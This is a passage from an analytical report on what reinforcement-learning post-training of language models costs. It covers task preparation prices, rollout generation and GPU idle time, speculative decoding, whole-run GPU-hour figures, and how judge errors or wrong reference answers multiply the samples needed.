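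Spending on environments looks small once research computing is included. Barber and Denain cite a projection of about $19 billion for OpenAI's research and development computing in 2026. The largest figure for environments is the $1 billion or more that Anthropic had reportedly discussed spending over a year. Actual spending may have been far lower. *RL Environments for Agentic AI*, by Wing VC, an investment firm with an interest in the market, estimates tens of millions of dollars a year.

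### Do cheap tasks waste compute?

If computing is the larger cost, a developer might do better to spend more on each task. Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu (2025), in *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute*, made this case in August 2025. Their company, Mechanize, sells training environments. They expected rollouts to reach about 500,000 tokens within a year, and took $15 per million tokens from the API price of Grok 4, a model from xAI. With 64 rollouts per task, one training run would cost

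64 × 500,000 × $15 / 1,000,000 = $480 per task

Using the task five times raises the total to $2,400. They argue that it would make little sense to spend $2,400 on computing for a task that cost $100 and teaches the policy little. For the 100,000-token rollouts they were already seeing, the same calculation gives $96 per run and $480 over five uses. They therefore considered it inefficient to spend much less than $500 on preparing each task at the time, and predicted that this would rise to a few thousand dollars within about a year.

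In the Alignment Forum post *Trust me bro, just one more RL scale up*, ryan_greenblatt (2025) estimated that a long rollout costs $0.10 to $1, far below the $7.50 in Mechanize's calculation. With 100 to 1,000 rollouts, computing for a hard software task would cost $10 to $1,000. When a commenter pointed him to Mechanize's post, he replied that the post probably overstated spending on the average environment by ten times or more.

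The two sides roughly agree on the number of rollouts, since 64 in each of five runs makes 320, but they disagree on the price of each one. Greenblatt expected companies to train on many smaller tasks, often with less reasoning, and noted that API prices can easily be three times what the computing costs the company. A rollout of 100,000 tokens at a third of the API price costs 50 cents, well within his range. The commenter objected that hard software tasks often take millions of tokens, and Greenblatt accepted that the gap narrows for the hardest tasks.

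They also disagree about how much to spend on tasks for each dollar of computing. Greenblatt expected spending on environments to be about a tenth of spending on reinforcement learning compute, because companies can buy more computing faster than they can expand the supply of good tasks. Mechanize argues that a developer needs both tasks and computing, but this doesn't establish the right ratio. The ratio depends on how much more a policy learns from a $2,000 task than from a $200 one, which the post doesn't measure.

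Fu and colleagues provide some indirect evidence that better tasks matter. They fine-tuned models on successful solutions either from their own environments or from SWE-rebench. On a standard bug-fixing test, a 32-billion-parameter model scored 62.4% with their data and 50.2% with SWE-rebench data. The difference was much smaller for a 72-billion-parameter model, which scored 66.0% and 63.4%. The comparison involves no reinforcement learning, and the better tasks were also built by machine, so it supports careful selection more than it supports paying experts thousands of dollars.

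By early 2026, the forecast price of a few thousand dollars looked too high for a typical purchase, though the year still had months to run. Barber and Denain heard about prices of $200 to $2,000, which were closer to the few hundred dollars implied by Greenblatt's correction. That range covered only tasks that companies bought, and an average that included mined and generated tasks would be lower. DeepSeek, for example, used 24,667 coding tasks from GitHub to train its V3.2 model, according to Kourabi and Patel, so the predicted move away from cheap tasks was far from complete.

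Demand for more elaborate environments has continued to grow. In autumn 2026, Inc. Russia reported that Halluminate, a nine-person company that simulates financial work, claimed annualised revenue of more than $50 million. That figure doesn't show whether the price per task has risen, because the company may be selling more tasks.

### Spreading the cost over rollouts

A $500 task used for 64 rollouts in each of five runs adds

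$500 / (64 × 5) = $1.56 per rollout

In a single run it would add $7.81. The table applies the same division to other preparation costs.

| Task | Preparation | 16 rollouts, one run | 64 rollouts, one run | 64 rollouts, five runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machine-built repository task | $19.66 | $1.23 | $0.31 | $0.06 |
| Clinician's rubric | $29.50 | $1.84 | $0.46 | $0.09 |
| Repository task after selection | $163 | $10.19 | $2.55 | $0.51 |
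| Task made to order | $500 | $31.25 | $7.81 | $1.56 |
| Expensive task made to order | $2,000 | $125.00 | $31.25 | $6.25 |

The $1.56 is about a fifth of Mechanize's $7.50 per rollout, but about three times the cost of a 50-cent rollout. For a task that costs $500 to prepare, generation costs as much as preparation after 1,000 rollouts at 50 cents each, or about 67 at $7.50.

Tasks can't be reused indefinitely because they become too easy as policies improve. One of Epoch's interviewees suggested discarding a task once the policy solves it about 70% of the time. MiniMax removed problems that were easy for its model before starting the next stage of training. Halluminate's chief executive, Jerry Wu, estimates that environments must double in complexity every six to eight months to remain useful for leading models, although he has an interest in selling new ones. A developer who plans on five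 runs but retires a $500 task after two pays $3.91 per rollout. Website copies may last longer than the tasks written for them, since the developer can write harder tasks for the same site.

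## What does it cost to generate the answers that are scored?

For each task, the policy writes a group of answers, one token at a time. For each token, the GPU reads the model's weights and a stored record of the text so far. *History Doesn't Repeat Itself but Rollouts Rhyme* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) explains that memory speed limits this work, which leaves much of the GPU's computing power unused. During the update, the whole answer already exists, so the GPU can process many of its tokens at once.

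Reasoning answers are long. In the maths job that Zhou and colleagues traced, the median answer had 8,388 tokens, a tenth of the answers had more than 18,543, and the longest had about 32,000. The average was 9,839 tokens, so a training step with 64 prompts and 16 answers per prompt produces about 10 million tokens. Generating them would cost about $6 at Thinking Machines' price for Qwen3-8B. Running ten seconds of tests on each of the 1,024 answers would cost 11 cents.

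The cost can rise as training continues. In a study by He and colleagues, a 32-billion-parameter model's average answer grew from about 1,000 tokens to 10,000 in 320 steps. At a constant price per token, the average answer would then cost about ten times as much.

### Generation's share of a training step

Several teams have timed the stages of a training step. Iso, Mitra and colleagues at NVIDIA (2026) trained two versions of Qwen3-8B on maths in *Accelerating RL Post-Training Rollouts via System-Integrated Speculative Decoding*: one that could already reason at length, and the base model, which had only been pretrained. Gao, Zhao and colleagues (2025) trained a 14-billion-parameter model on three kinds of task in *RollPacker*, with groups of eight answers and a limit of 16,000 tokens per answer. The 32-billion-parameter models trained by He and colleagues had the same limit.

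| Source | Policy and GPUs | Task | Generation | Scoring | Update and other work |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iso and colleagues | Qwen3-8B, 32 GB200s | Maths | 72% | not separate | 28% |
| Iso and colleagues | Qwen3-8B-Base, 32 GB200s | Maths | 66% | not separate | 34% |
| Gao and colleagues | Qwen2.5-14B, 32 H800s | Maths | 72% | 5% | 23% |
| Gao and colleagues | Qwen2.5-14B, 32 H800s | Code | 66% | 13% | 21% |
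| Gao and colleagues | Qwen2.5-14B, 32 H800s | Answers graded by a 7B judge | 71% | 7% | 22% |
| He and colleagues | 32B model | Maths | 91% | 2% | 7% |
| He and colleagues | 32B model | Code | 84% | 7% | 9% |

The columns don't cover exactly the same work. In NVIDIA's breakdown, "other work" includes recomputing each token's probability, which took about 18 seconds per step, and moving new weights to the generation software, which took about two seconds. The breakdown has no scoring stage, but its stages add up to the whole step, so scoring must happen inside one of them or alongside them. Gao and colleagues say scoring and the reference model's pass together take less than 15% of the time, which suggests their scoring column includes both.

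Longer answers increase generation's share. When He and colleagues raised the limit to 32,000 tokens or more, it passed 95%.

Instant scoring would have shortened Gao and colleagues' training steps by at most 5% for maths and 13% for coding. Even cheap unit tests can therefore account for an eighth of the GPU bill if they run as a separate stage. DeepSeek's training software avoids most of this cost by running program checks while other work continues.

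Generation's share of training time is harder to convert into a share of cost when a developer runs generation and updating on separate GPUs, as the Allen Institute for AI did for Olmo 3. In *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (2026), Morrison, Smith and Strubell measured energy instead. Generation used 87% of the energy for the post-training specific to the 32-billion-parameter Think model. The generating GPUs drew about 600 watts each, while the training GPUs drew only 130 to 220 because they spent about three quarters of the time waiting for rollouts. An idle GPU uses less electricity but costs the same to rent, so generation's share of the rental bill may be well below 87%.

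### Waiting for the longest answer

In synchronous training, the update can't start until every answer in the batch is finished. Three quarters of the answers in Gao and colleagues' tests had fewer than about 1,100 tokens, but the longest reached 16,000. At a hypothetical 50 tokens per second, an answer of 1,100 tokens takes 22 seconds and one of 16,000 takes more than five minutes. More GPUs can do little to speed up the longest answer, because each token depends on the ones before it.

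He et al. monitored a maths job on 64 GPUs and found that the first GPU to finish sat idle for about 76% of the rollout stage. They report that more than 46% of GPU capacity goes unused in leading training systems. At $2 per GPU-hour, leaving 46% of the capacity of 64 GPUs unused costs about $59 per hour.

Gao and colleagues reduce the waiting by grouping the long answers together:

1. In a short round, the software starts 25% more prompts than it needs, and 25% more answers to each prompt. It therefore starts 1.56 rollouts for every one it will use.
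2. It keeps the prompts and answers that finish first and cancels the rest.
3. Prompts that took too long go into a queue. When the queue holds enough of them for a batch, the software runs a long round in which every answer can continue to the token limit.

In a coding test with one long round after every four short ones, this made training 1.48 times as fast, cutting GPU-hours by about a third. Together with other software improvements, it made training 2.03 to 2.56 times as fast as on veRL, a widely used system, so the same run would need 51% to 61% fewer GPU-hours.

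Cancelling slow answers could change what the policy learns. Zhou and colleagues found that correct answers in an image-understanding task were generally longer than wrong ones, so a rule that keeps the fastest answers to a prompt might discard too many correct ones. However, Gao and colleagues saw almost identical accuracy with and without their method on the tasks they tested.

The waste can be larger with coding agents, which also keep containers open while the policy writes. Chen, Cheang and Patel (2026), in *RL Systems Mind the Gap*, trained a 235-billion-parameter Qwen model to fix software, using 192 GPUs for generation and 64 for updates. They started extra rollouts and discarded the unfinished ones once a batch was full. In total, they discarded 60% of the rollouts they started. The share of tokens discarded may differ, because the software stopped many of these rollouts partway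 through.

Asynchronous training, which generates new answers while the model is being updated, saved about a third of the GPU-hours in Zhou and colleagues' small maths run. But the training GPUs still have to wait if answers are generated too slowly. Olmo 3's training was fully asynchronous, and its training GPUs were still mostly idle. The developer can then move some GPUs from updating to generation, if the remaining training GPUs have enough memory for the update.

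### Groups that teach the policy nothing

A rollout can finish on time and still be wasted if its group turns out to be uninformative, with the same score for every answer. Suppose the scores are pass-or-fail and each answer is correct with probability q, independently of the others. All G answers in a group pass with probability q^G and all fail with probability (1 − q)^G, so the chance of a useful group is

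**P = 1 − q^G − (1 − q)^G**

On average, the policy has to generate 1/P groups to get a useful one, which takes G/P rollouts. At 0.59 cents for each maths rollout, groups of eight give these costs:

| Success rate | Useful groups | Rollouts per useful group | Generation cost per useful group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 99% | 8.1 | 4.8 cents |
| 10% or 90% | 57% | 14 | 8.3 cents |
| 1% or 99% | 8% | 104 | 61 cents |

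A useful group, meaning one whose scores are not all the same, costs about thirteen times as much at a success rate of 1% as at 50%. If each rollout costs 50 cents, the price rises from about $4 to $52. The developer also pays to score the useless groups, because nobody can tell that a group's scores are all the same until the last one comes in.

Larger groups are more likely to be useful, meaning that they contain both passes and failures, but they also require more rollouts. At a success rate of 1%, 15% of groups of 16 are useful, and 47% of groups of 64. A useful group therefore takes about 108 rollouts on average with groups of 16 and 135 with groups of 64, compared with 104 with groups of eight. When the success rate q is very small, the probability P that a group of G rollouts is useful is close to G·q, so the average number of rollouts per useful group, G/P, is close to 1/q whatever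 the group size. At a 1% success rate, 1/q is 100, which is the average number of attempts the policy needs to find one success.

For very hard tasks, a large group gives the policy many more answers to compare and takes only slightly more rollouts per useful group. Chen, Cheang and Patel describe using groups of 64 for writing GPU code, whereas most groups have 8 or 16. At a success rate of 10%, however, large groups are wasteful by this measure, because a useful group takes 64 rollouts at a group size of 64 and 14 at a group size of 8.

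The formula applies to one task at a time. If the policy always solves half the tasks and never solves the others, its average success rate is 50%, but every group is useless. The formula also counts all useful groups equally, although the policy may learn less from a group with a single success than from one with equal numbers of successes and failures.

Easy tasks wasted more generation than hard ones in another of Chen, Cheang and Patel's runs, which trained GLM-5, an open model, on groups of 16 answers. In 55% of groups, every answer passed. This would happen about half the time on a task with a 96% success rate, so much of the generation can be wasted even on tasks the policy sometimes fails. Even if all the other groups were useful, each useful group would have cost 2.2 times as much as generating a single group. The 128 training GPUs also waited 74% of the time, partly because the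 software discarded so many groups. At $2 per GPU-hour, that waiting cost about $190 per hour.

### Avoiding useless groups

Developers can test tasks before the run and remove those that the policy always or never solves. Whether this saves money depends on how often training uses each task. Suppose the policy always solves 550 of 1,000 tasks, and training samples a group of 16 rollouts per task. One pass through all the tasks takes 16,000 rollouts. Testing each task ten times takes 10,000 rollouts, and each pass through the remaining 450 takes 7,200. Filtering therefore adds 1,200 rollouts if training makes one pass, but saves 7,600 of 32,000 if it makes two.

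Ten attempts also give only a rough estimate of the success rate. A policy that succeeds on a task 90% of the time passes all ten attempts about 35% of the time, so the filter would remove some tasks that could still produce useful groups.

The scores from training itself can replace some of this testing without extra computation. In *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025) tracked how often the policy solved each maths problem and removed any problem with a pass rate of 90% or more from all later passes. This raised the accuracy that training was approaching. The method saves nothing on the first pass, so it would have been little use in the production job in Zhou and colleagues' study that ended before its first pass was complete.

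Khatri and colleagues also improved the results by leaving uninformative groups out of the update, although generating those groups still used compute. Another method, dynamic sampling, keeps generating new groups until the batch contains enough informative ones. With groups of eight answers and a success rate of 10%, a batch of 128 informative groups would require generating about 225 groups in total. Each update then uses a full batch, but each step takes more compute.

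Changing only the group size may matter less than the formula implies. When Khatri and colleagues varied the group size from 8 to 32 and kept total rollouts per step fixed, the relationship between compute and accuracy hardly changed. The final pass rate on their problems was about 60%, so this result is weak evidence about tasks that the policy solves 1% of the time.

### Generating the same answers faster

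Speculative decoding produces several tokens in roughly the time it normally takes to produce one. A small draft model predicts the next few tokens, and the policy checks them all in a single pass and keeps those before the first rejection. The acceptance rule preserves the policy's probabilities, so the method shouldn't change what the policy learns.

Iso and colleagues measured the effect on their two maths runs. The costs below are based on an assumed price of $2 per GPU-hour, which is low for a GB200 because it is newer and more powerful than the H800.

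| | Reasoning model, ordinary | Reasoning model, with draft | Base model, ordinary | Base model, with draft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generation per step | 133.6 s | 87.0 s | 100.0 s | 56.6 s |
| Whole step | 185.3 s | 137.4 s | 151.2 s | 107.5 s |
| Cost per step, 32 GPUs | $3.29 | $2.44 | $2.69 | $1.91 |

The method saved 26% of the GPU time for the reasoning model and 29% for the base model, and accuracy followed almost the same path as without it. The rest of the step limits how much faster generation can help. If generation takes a fraction R of the step and becomes s times as fast, the whole step becomes

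**1 / (R/s + 1 − R)**

times as fast. For the reasoning model, R is 0.72, so even instant generation would make the step only 3.6 times as fast.

*NgramRL* (2026) points out that the draft model occupies GPU memory that training already fills, and that the policy it has to predict changes at every step. In NVIDIA's tests, the changing policy did little harm if the team had prepared the draft model on the policy's own answers to the training questions. Updating the draft model during training then added almost nothing. With a draft model prepared on general conversations, the reasoning model generated answers only 1.19 times as fast as without one, compared with 1.53 times for the draft model prepared on the policy's own answers.

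Guessing tokens ahead can slow generation if the settings are badly chosen. Guessing five tokens at a time instead of three made the reasoning model slower than it was with ordinary generation. Guessing from repeated sequences of tokens, without a draft model, nearly doubled its generation time.

He and colleagues had more success reusing earlier answers to the same prompt. When a prompt came up again in the next pass through the data, 75% to 95% of the tokens in the new answer matched sequences from the old ones. Their system uses the old answers as guesses for the new ones, and uses their lengths to divide the work more evenly among the GPUs. It trained models up to 2.6 times as fast as existing systems, but it depends on prompts being repeated.

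The savings from different methods also overlap. In *Accelerating RL Post-Training with Speculative Decoding in NeMo RL*, Iso, Mitra and colleagues tried speculative decoding in asynchronous training. Each step became only 1.24 times as fast, because much of the generation already happened during other work. They expect larger gains for larger models and project that a 235-billion-parameter model on 2,048 GPUs would train about 2.5 times as fast, but that figure comes from a simulator.

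Faster generation makes scoring a larger share of the time in each training step. If Gao and colleagues' coding run had generated answers twice as fast with no other change, scoring would have grown from 13% of the step to 19%. They found that scoring became a bottleneck as generation sped up, so their system scores each answer as soon as it is complete. This made training another 23.9% faster on average.

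### GPU-hours for complete runs

The table below converts published GPU-hours to dollars at $2 per GPU-hour, the H800 price used in Epoch AI's *What went into training DeepSeek R1*. Programs supplied many or all of the scores in these runs. The smallest runs are from *CantoneseLLM v2* (Cheng, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), which trained two models to reason in Cantonese.

| Run | GPU-hours | Cost at $2 |
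|---|---|---|
| CantoneseLLM v2, 8B | 441 | $900 |
| CantoneseLLM v2, 30B | 1,256 | $2,500 |
| Olmo 3 Instruct, 32B (all post-training after the shared stages) | 7,128 | $14,000 |
| Olmo 3 Think, 7B (preference training and reinforcement learning) | 10,046 | $20,000 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 40,960 | $82,000 |
| Olmo 3 Think, 32B (preference training and reinforcement learning) | 96,561 | $193,000 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | 100,000 | $200,000 |
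| Khatri and colleagues' largest run, 8B | 100,000 | $200,000 |
| Olmo 3.1 Think, 32B (21-day extension) | 113,000 | $226,000 |

These GPU-hours aren't equivalent, because the runs used different chips. DeepSeek used H800s, Olmo's developers used H100s, and Khatri and colleagues used GB200s, which do more work per hour and cost more to rent.

DeepSeek trained two models with reinforcement learning, R1 and an experimental version called R1-Zero. Khatri and colleagues' figure of about 100,000 GPU-hours is for R1-Zero. CTV News' *China's DeepSeek says its hit AI model cost just US$294,000 to train* reports that R1, which also used reward models for general requests, took 80 hours on 512 GPUs, or about 41,000 GPU-hours. Together, the two runs account for 141,000 of the 147,000 GPU-hours that Lambert reports. At $2 per GPU-hour, 147,000 GPU-hours cost $294,000, the figure in the headline. This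 excludes pretraining the base model, which cost about $5.3 million at the same rate.

Long reasoning adds a lot of compute. The Think version of the 32-billion-parameter Olmo model took 13.5 times as many GPU-hours as the Instruct version, which gives shorter answers. The Think version's rollouts averaged over 10,000 tokens, and its training GPUs processed 33 times as many tokens during reinforcement learning as the Instruct version's did.

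The two Olmo Think entries may overlap, so adding them could count some hours twice. The total of 96,561 GPU-hours may cover only the original reinforcement learning, which *Olmo 3* (2025) reports took five days. That would have required about 800 GPUs, and the project's cluster had 1,024. But the total may instead include part of the 21-day extension.

The training GPUs processed about 18.7 billion tokens for the 32-billion-parameter Think model, or about 1.9 million rollouts at 10,000 tokens each. The whole run, including the smaller cost of preference training, therefore cost roughly 10 cents per rollout. Scoring each rollout with a ten-second unit test would add about 0.1% to that. A verdict from Gemma 4 26B, at its HealthBench price, would add less than 0.5%, but one from Claude Opus 4.6, at 13.3 cents, would more than double the cost.

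The final run is also a small part of what a developer spends. Morrison and colleagues found that experiments and failed runs used 91% to 93% of the GPU-hours that the Olmo project spent on reinforcement learning. If the same proportions hold for the 32-billion-parameter Think model, whose final run cost $193,000, total spending was about $2.1 million to $2.8 million.

Stopping experiments early can reduce that total. Khatri and colleagues used more than 400,000 GPU-hours, or over $800,000 at this price, to compare training methods. They found that as compute increases, accuracy rises slowly, then quickly, and then levels off. By fitting an S-shaped curve to the first 8,000 GPU-hours of a run, they could predict the result at 16,000. A developer who stopped an unpromising run after 8,000 GPU-hours would save the other 8,000, or $16,000. Stopping much sooner is risky because some methods that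 looked better at first ended up worse, and the team left the first 1,500 GPU-hours out of most of its fits.

### How much can the policy learn from each token?

Toby Ord of the University of Oxford argues that reinforcement learning wastes compute for a more basic reason. His essay *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (Oxford AIGI, 2025) compares how much information a model receives for each token it processes. Information is measured in bits, and one bit is the amount gained from the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely.

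In pretraining, the model predicts each token of an existing text and then receives the correct one. Identifying one token in a vocabulary of about 100,000 takes about 16 bits. Much of the text is predictable, so Ord estimates that the model gains at most about 3 bits of information per token for most of pretraining.

In reinforcement learning with pass-or-fail scores, the model writes the whole answer before it learns anything. For a success rate q, the score contains

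**H(q) = −q·log₂(q) − (1 − q)·log₂(1 − q)** bits.

A pass-or-fail score provides at most one bit of information, when the chance of passing, q, is 50%. This falls to 0.47 bits when q is 10% and 0.08 bits when q is 1%. The score for a 10,000-token maths answer therefore provides at most 0.0001 bits per token, about 30,000 times less than pretraining. For an agent that writes a million tokens before it gets a score, the figure is about three million times less than pretraining. At $0.60 per million tokens, generating enough text for one bit costs at least 0.6 cents for maths answers and 60 cents for the agent, even if scoring is free.

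Ord acknowledges that these figures are maximums and that a model may learn much less from either kind of training. Ord also notes that a bit about whether the model completed a task may be worth far more than a bit about the wording of a careless internet comment. Partial credit could provide more than one bit per answer, though Ord doubts that a model could use more than a few. On HealthBench, a judge marks an average of 11.6 criteria, which could contain up to 11.6 bits, but training usually combines them into a single score.

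Reinforcement learning has worked despite this limit. To explain this, Ord hypothesizes that reinforcement learning produces deep skill in the areas developers train on, while pretraining gives a model its breadth. The calculation of bits alone can't establish this hypothesis.

*How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, by Ord, uses OpenAI's published results to estimate that reinforcement learning needs about 10,000 times as much computing to match the improvement from using 100 times as much computing when answering questions. Getting few bits of information per token doesn't explain this by itself. If every bit took 30,000 times as much computing throughout training, reinforcement learning would need far more computing from the start, but doubling the amount would still help as much as before. The returns would worsen only if the computing needed for each useful bit rose during training,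 which could happen as answers get longer.

Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) responds to the claim about returns but not to the calculation of bits. Epoch AI accepts that reinforcement learning helps largely by letting models make good use of longer answers, but objects that the 10,000-fold estimate relies on a few points from charts whose horizontal axes have no numbers. Better training methods may also have improved the returns since then. Khatri and colleagues' method, for instance, improved more than twice as fast as standard GRPO for each tenfold increase in compute, although at a much smaller scale than OpenAI's runs.

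Epoch AI argues that the cost of reaching a fixed level of ability falls by a factor of very roughly five to ten each year. In April 2025, one OpenAI model needed about 43 million output tokens to solve 27% of FrontierMath, a set of difficult maths problems. Eight months later, a newer one needed about 5 million, at about a third of the cost. This is mainly evidence about the cost of using finished models. Cheaper tokens may also lower the cost of training, but a developer working on the hardest tasks can't count on shorter answers, because those tasks often need more steps.

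## How do wrong scores change the price of a useful one?

A wrong score costs as much as a right one. A policy can still learn from a judge that makes random mistakes, but it needs more scores, and each extra score requires another rollout. A cheap judge that makes many mistakes can therefore cost more in total than an expensive one that makes few.

### The price of random errors

Suppose every answer is either right or wrong, and the judge flips the true score with probability ε. A right answer scores 1 with probability 1 − ε, and a wrong answer scores 1 with probability ε. The average gap between right and wrong answers is therefore

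(1 − ε) − ε = 1 − 2ε

The gap is 1 with no errors and 0.8 with 10% errors. With 50% errors it is 0, because the scores are then random.

Errors shrink the gap but not the random variation in the scores. If the policy solves a task half the time, half the scores are 1 with or without errors. Averaging n scores reduces the random variation by a factor of √n, so a gap of 0.8 takes 1/0.8², or about 1.6, times as many samples to stand out as clearly as a gap of 1. In general, an error rate of ε multiplies the number of samples needed by 1/(1 − 2ε)², which is about 1.2 at 5% errors, 2.8 at 20% and 6.3 at 30%.

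The cost of learning as much as one error-free sample would teach is then

**C = (g + c) / (1 − 2ε)²**

where c is the marginal cost of scoring and g is the cost of generating the rollout, running its environment and training on it. The formula leaves out preparation, because a developer can sample extra rollouts for tasks that are already scorable.

| | Accurate judge | Cheap judge |
|---|---|---|
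| Price per score | $0.01 | $0.0005 |
| Error rate | 5% | 20% |
| Samples needed | 1.2 | 2.8 |
| Cost C if a rollout costs $0.02 | $0.037 | $0.057 |
| Cost C if a rollout costs $0.001 | $0.014 | $0.004 |

The accurate judge costs 20 times as much per score as the cheap one, but it is the better choice when a rollout costs more than about 0.7 cents. The long maths rollout, at about one cent, is just above that threshold, and the short video-understanding rollout, at 0.2 cents, is well below it.

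A free check also adds to costs if it makes errors. If it flips 10% of scores, a one-cent rollout effectively costs 1.6 cents, so a developer could pay up to about 0.6 cents per score for a perfect check and still save money.

If the cheap judge's mistakes were independent, calling it three times and taking the majority verdict would be better still. The error rate would fall from 20% to 10.4%, and with two-cent rollouts the cost would be 3.4 cents, less than with the accurate judge. The benefit would be smaller if the judge repeated its mistakes across calls.

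### Hard tasks and unequal error rates

Real judges rarely make both kinds of mistake equally often. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, replace 1 − 2ε with

J = 1 − (share of wrong answers accepted) − (share of right answers rejected)

A perfect judge has J = 1 and a coin toss has J = 0. If J is negative, wrong answers score higher on average than right ones. Under GRPO, the average advantage of right answers exceeds that of wrong answers by J/σ, where σ is the standard deviation of the scores.

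The same expression shows what happens when the policy doesn't solve half its tasks. If it succeeds with probability q, and a share s of all its answers score 1, the number of samples needed rises by a factor of

**s(1 − s) / ( q(1 − q) · J² )**

When the success rate is 50% and the error rates are equal, this reduces to the simple formula. The result can be very different on harder tasks.

| Judge's errors | Success rate 50% | 10% | 1% |
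|---|---|---|---|
| Flips 10% of all scores | 1.6 | 2.6 | 15 |
| Flips 20% of all scores | 2.8 | 5.9 | 46 |
| Rejects 10% of right answers | 1.2 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| Accepts 10% of wrong answers | 1.2 | 2.1 | 12 |

When only 1% of answers are right, a judge that accepts 10% of wrong answers gives a score of 1 to about ten wrong answers for every right one. A judge whose only error is rejecting some right answers never rewards a mistake, so the main harm is that some right answers go unrewarded. This favours the rule-based maths checkers, whose errors are mostly rejections, over thin unit tests, which tend to accept faulty programs. The preference reverses once the policy is nearly always right, because rejected right answers then outnumber wrong answers.

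Hard tasks also lower the rollout cost at which an accurate judge becomes worth its price. At a success rate of 10%, the two judges in the example break even when a rollout costs about 0.3 cents, instead of 0.7.

Rad and colleagues predict a smaller penalty than the squared formula does. Their theory treats training as a smooth process in which chance differences between batches cancel out. Errors then only reduce the progress made in each step, so training takes about 1/J times as many steps. At J = 0.5, that means twice as many steps, while the squared formula gives four times as many samples. The smaller penalty is plausible when batches are large and steps are small, and the squared penalty is plausible when chance variation between samples limits progress.

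The choice of formula affects how the two judges compare. With 1/J and rollouts at two cents each, a useful score costs almost the same from either judge, at 3.3 cents from the accurate one and 3.4 cents from the cheap one. When a rollout costs a tenth of a cent, a useful score costs less from the cheap judge under both formulas.

### Experiments with random errors

To test the theory, Rad and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter model on about 10,000 Python problems and randomly changed the results of the unit tests. They ran each setting five times, for 1,410 steps per run. Before this training, the model solved 12.8% of the validation problems on its first attempt.

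| Wrong answers accepted | Right answers rejected | J | Problems solved after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 1.0 | 20.8% |
| 20% | 10% | 0.7 | 18.6% |
| 0% | 70% | 0.3 | 16.0% |
| 70% | 0% | 0.3 | 14.6% |
| 50% | 50% | 0 | 13.4% |
| 60% | 50% | −0.1 | 0.2% |

At J = 0.7, the policy improved 73% as much as it did with error-free scores. At J = 0.3, it improved 40% as much when the errors were rejections of correct answers and 23% as much when they were acceptances of wrong ones, which fits the prediction that accepting wrong answers is worse on hard tasks. When J was slightly negative, training destroyed nearly all the model's ability. All runs had the same number of steps, so the experiment doesn't show whether the noisy runs would have caught up with more training.

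In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) found much smaller losses. They trained Qwen3-8B on MBPP, a set of short Python problems with three unit tests each, using 374 problems for training and 90 for validation. In the main experiment, each time a problem came up, the software had a fixed probability of flipping all the test results for the whole group of rollouts.

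Without errors, the policy's average score late in training was 0.890, where 1 means that every program passes every test. The score was less than 0.01 lower at error rates up to 20%, 0.020 lower at 30%, and substantially lower from 40%. The true loss at 20% could be larger than 0.01, because the 95% confidence interval runs from a loss of 0.029 to a gain of 0.018.

Flipping every score in a group reverses the sign of every advantage. With flip probability p, the average update keeps its direction but is multiplied by 1 − 2p, as in the simple model. Flipping scores separately for each rollout also changes the ranking within the group, and this reduced performance more. At a 10% flip rate, the best score was 0.864 with separate flips for each rollout and 0.854 with separate flips for each test, compared with 0.900 without errors. The untrained model scored 0.487, so the policy lost about a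 tenth of its improvement. These settings had only two runs each.

Two kinds of errors can also have the same average effect but waste different amounts of generation. Plesner and colleagues describe a variant in which the software may flip all the passes in a group and, independently, all the failures. In a group that contains both, flipping only one of the two makes every score the same, so the group is uninformative. If each flip had a 10% chance, this would happen to 18% of such groups.

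A loss of one point at 20% errors is consistent with the estimate that training needs 2.8 times as many samples to make the same progress. The team gave every run about the same budget and compared final scores, so if the error-free run had more samples than it needed, a noisy run could learn more slowly and still finish close behind. Each run took about 64 GPU-hours, or $128 at $2 per hour. Under the simple formula, a developer without spare samples would need about $356 to make up for 20% errors.

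The policy also had some help from an error-free signal, a penalty of 0.25 for answers without a proper code block. The researchers can't fully separate what the policy learned about formatting from what it learned about coding. In a smaller test on multiple-choice science questions, the policy scored 0.600 without errors and 0.603 with 30% errors, but each setting had only one run.

### Experiments with wrong reference answers

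Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, studied a different kind of error and reached the opposite conclusion. They trained a 7-billion-parameter maths model on questions whose stored reference answers were wrong throughout the run.

Earlier studies had reported that models learn almost as well from wrong reference answers as from right ones. Zhu and Kang checked the dataset behind one of those studies and removed 16.4% of the supposedly wrong answers, because many were right. After this cleanup, accuracy was 1.5% lower than with correct data when 10% of the reference answers were wrong, and 9.8% lower when all of them were. Training on only wrong answers worked no better than rewarding the model just for putting an answer in a box.

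The team also tested the effect of human errors. It took 600 questions from BIRD, a dataset for turning plain-language questions into database queries, and found that 372 had faulty annotations. One researcher corrected each question and another checked the correction. Five models trained on the original questions were 5.7% to 12.1% less accurate than the same models trained on the corrected ones.

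If correcting and checking each question took an hour of work at $60, fixing all 600 would cost $36,000. Training SkyRL-SQL, a database-query model, on about the same number of samples took only $360 of computing. If the errors were random, buying several times as many rollouts would be far cheaper than fixing the data.

But extra rollouts don't help when a task's reference is wrong. Right answers then always score 0 and one particular wrong answer always scores 1, so J is negative whenever the policy gives that wrong answer. A dataset with 10% wrong references can have about the same error rate as a judge that flips 10% of scores at random. The random judge has a J of 0.8 on every task, and more samples reveal the right answer. In the dataset with wrong references, J is 1 on most tasks but negative on some of the others, where more samples reinforce the mistake.

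In Zhu and Kang's main experiment, the wrong references were mistakes the untrained model had made, so the policy could easily reproduce them. Its average reward during training was 149% higher with wrong references than with right ones. A developer watching only the reward would have thought the run was going well.

The errors' persistence probably explains much of the disagreement with Plesner and colleagues, who say their random flips don't represent a judge's persistent blind spots. The two teams also used different models and tasks, and nobody has compared both kinds of error in the same set-up at the same rate.

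### Correcting for known error rates

A developer who knows how often the judge makes each kind of mistake can adjust the scores. Cai and colleagues propose two ways to do this in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*.

The backward correction replaces each observed score r with

(r − a) / (1 − a − b)

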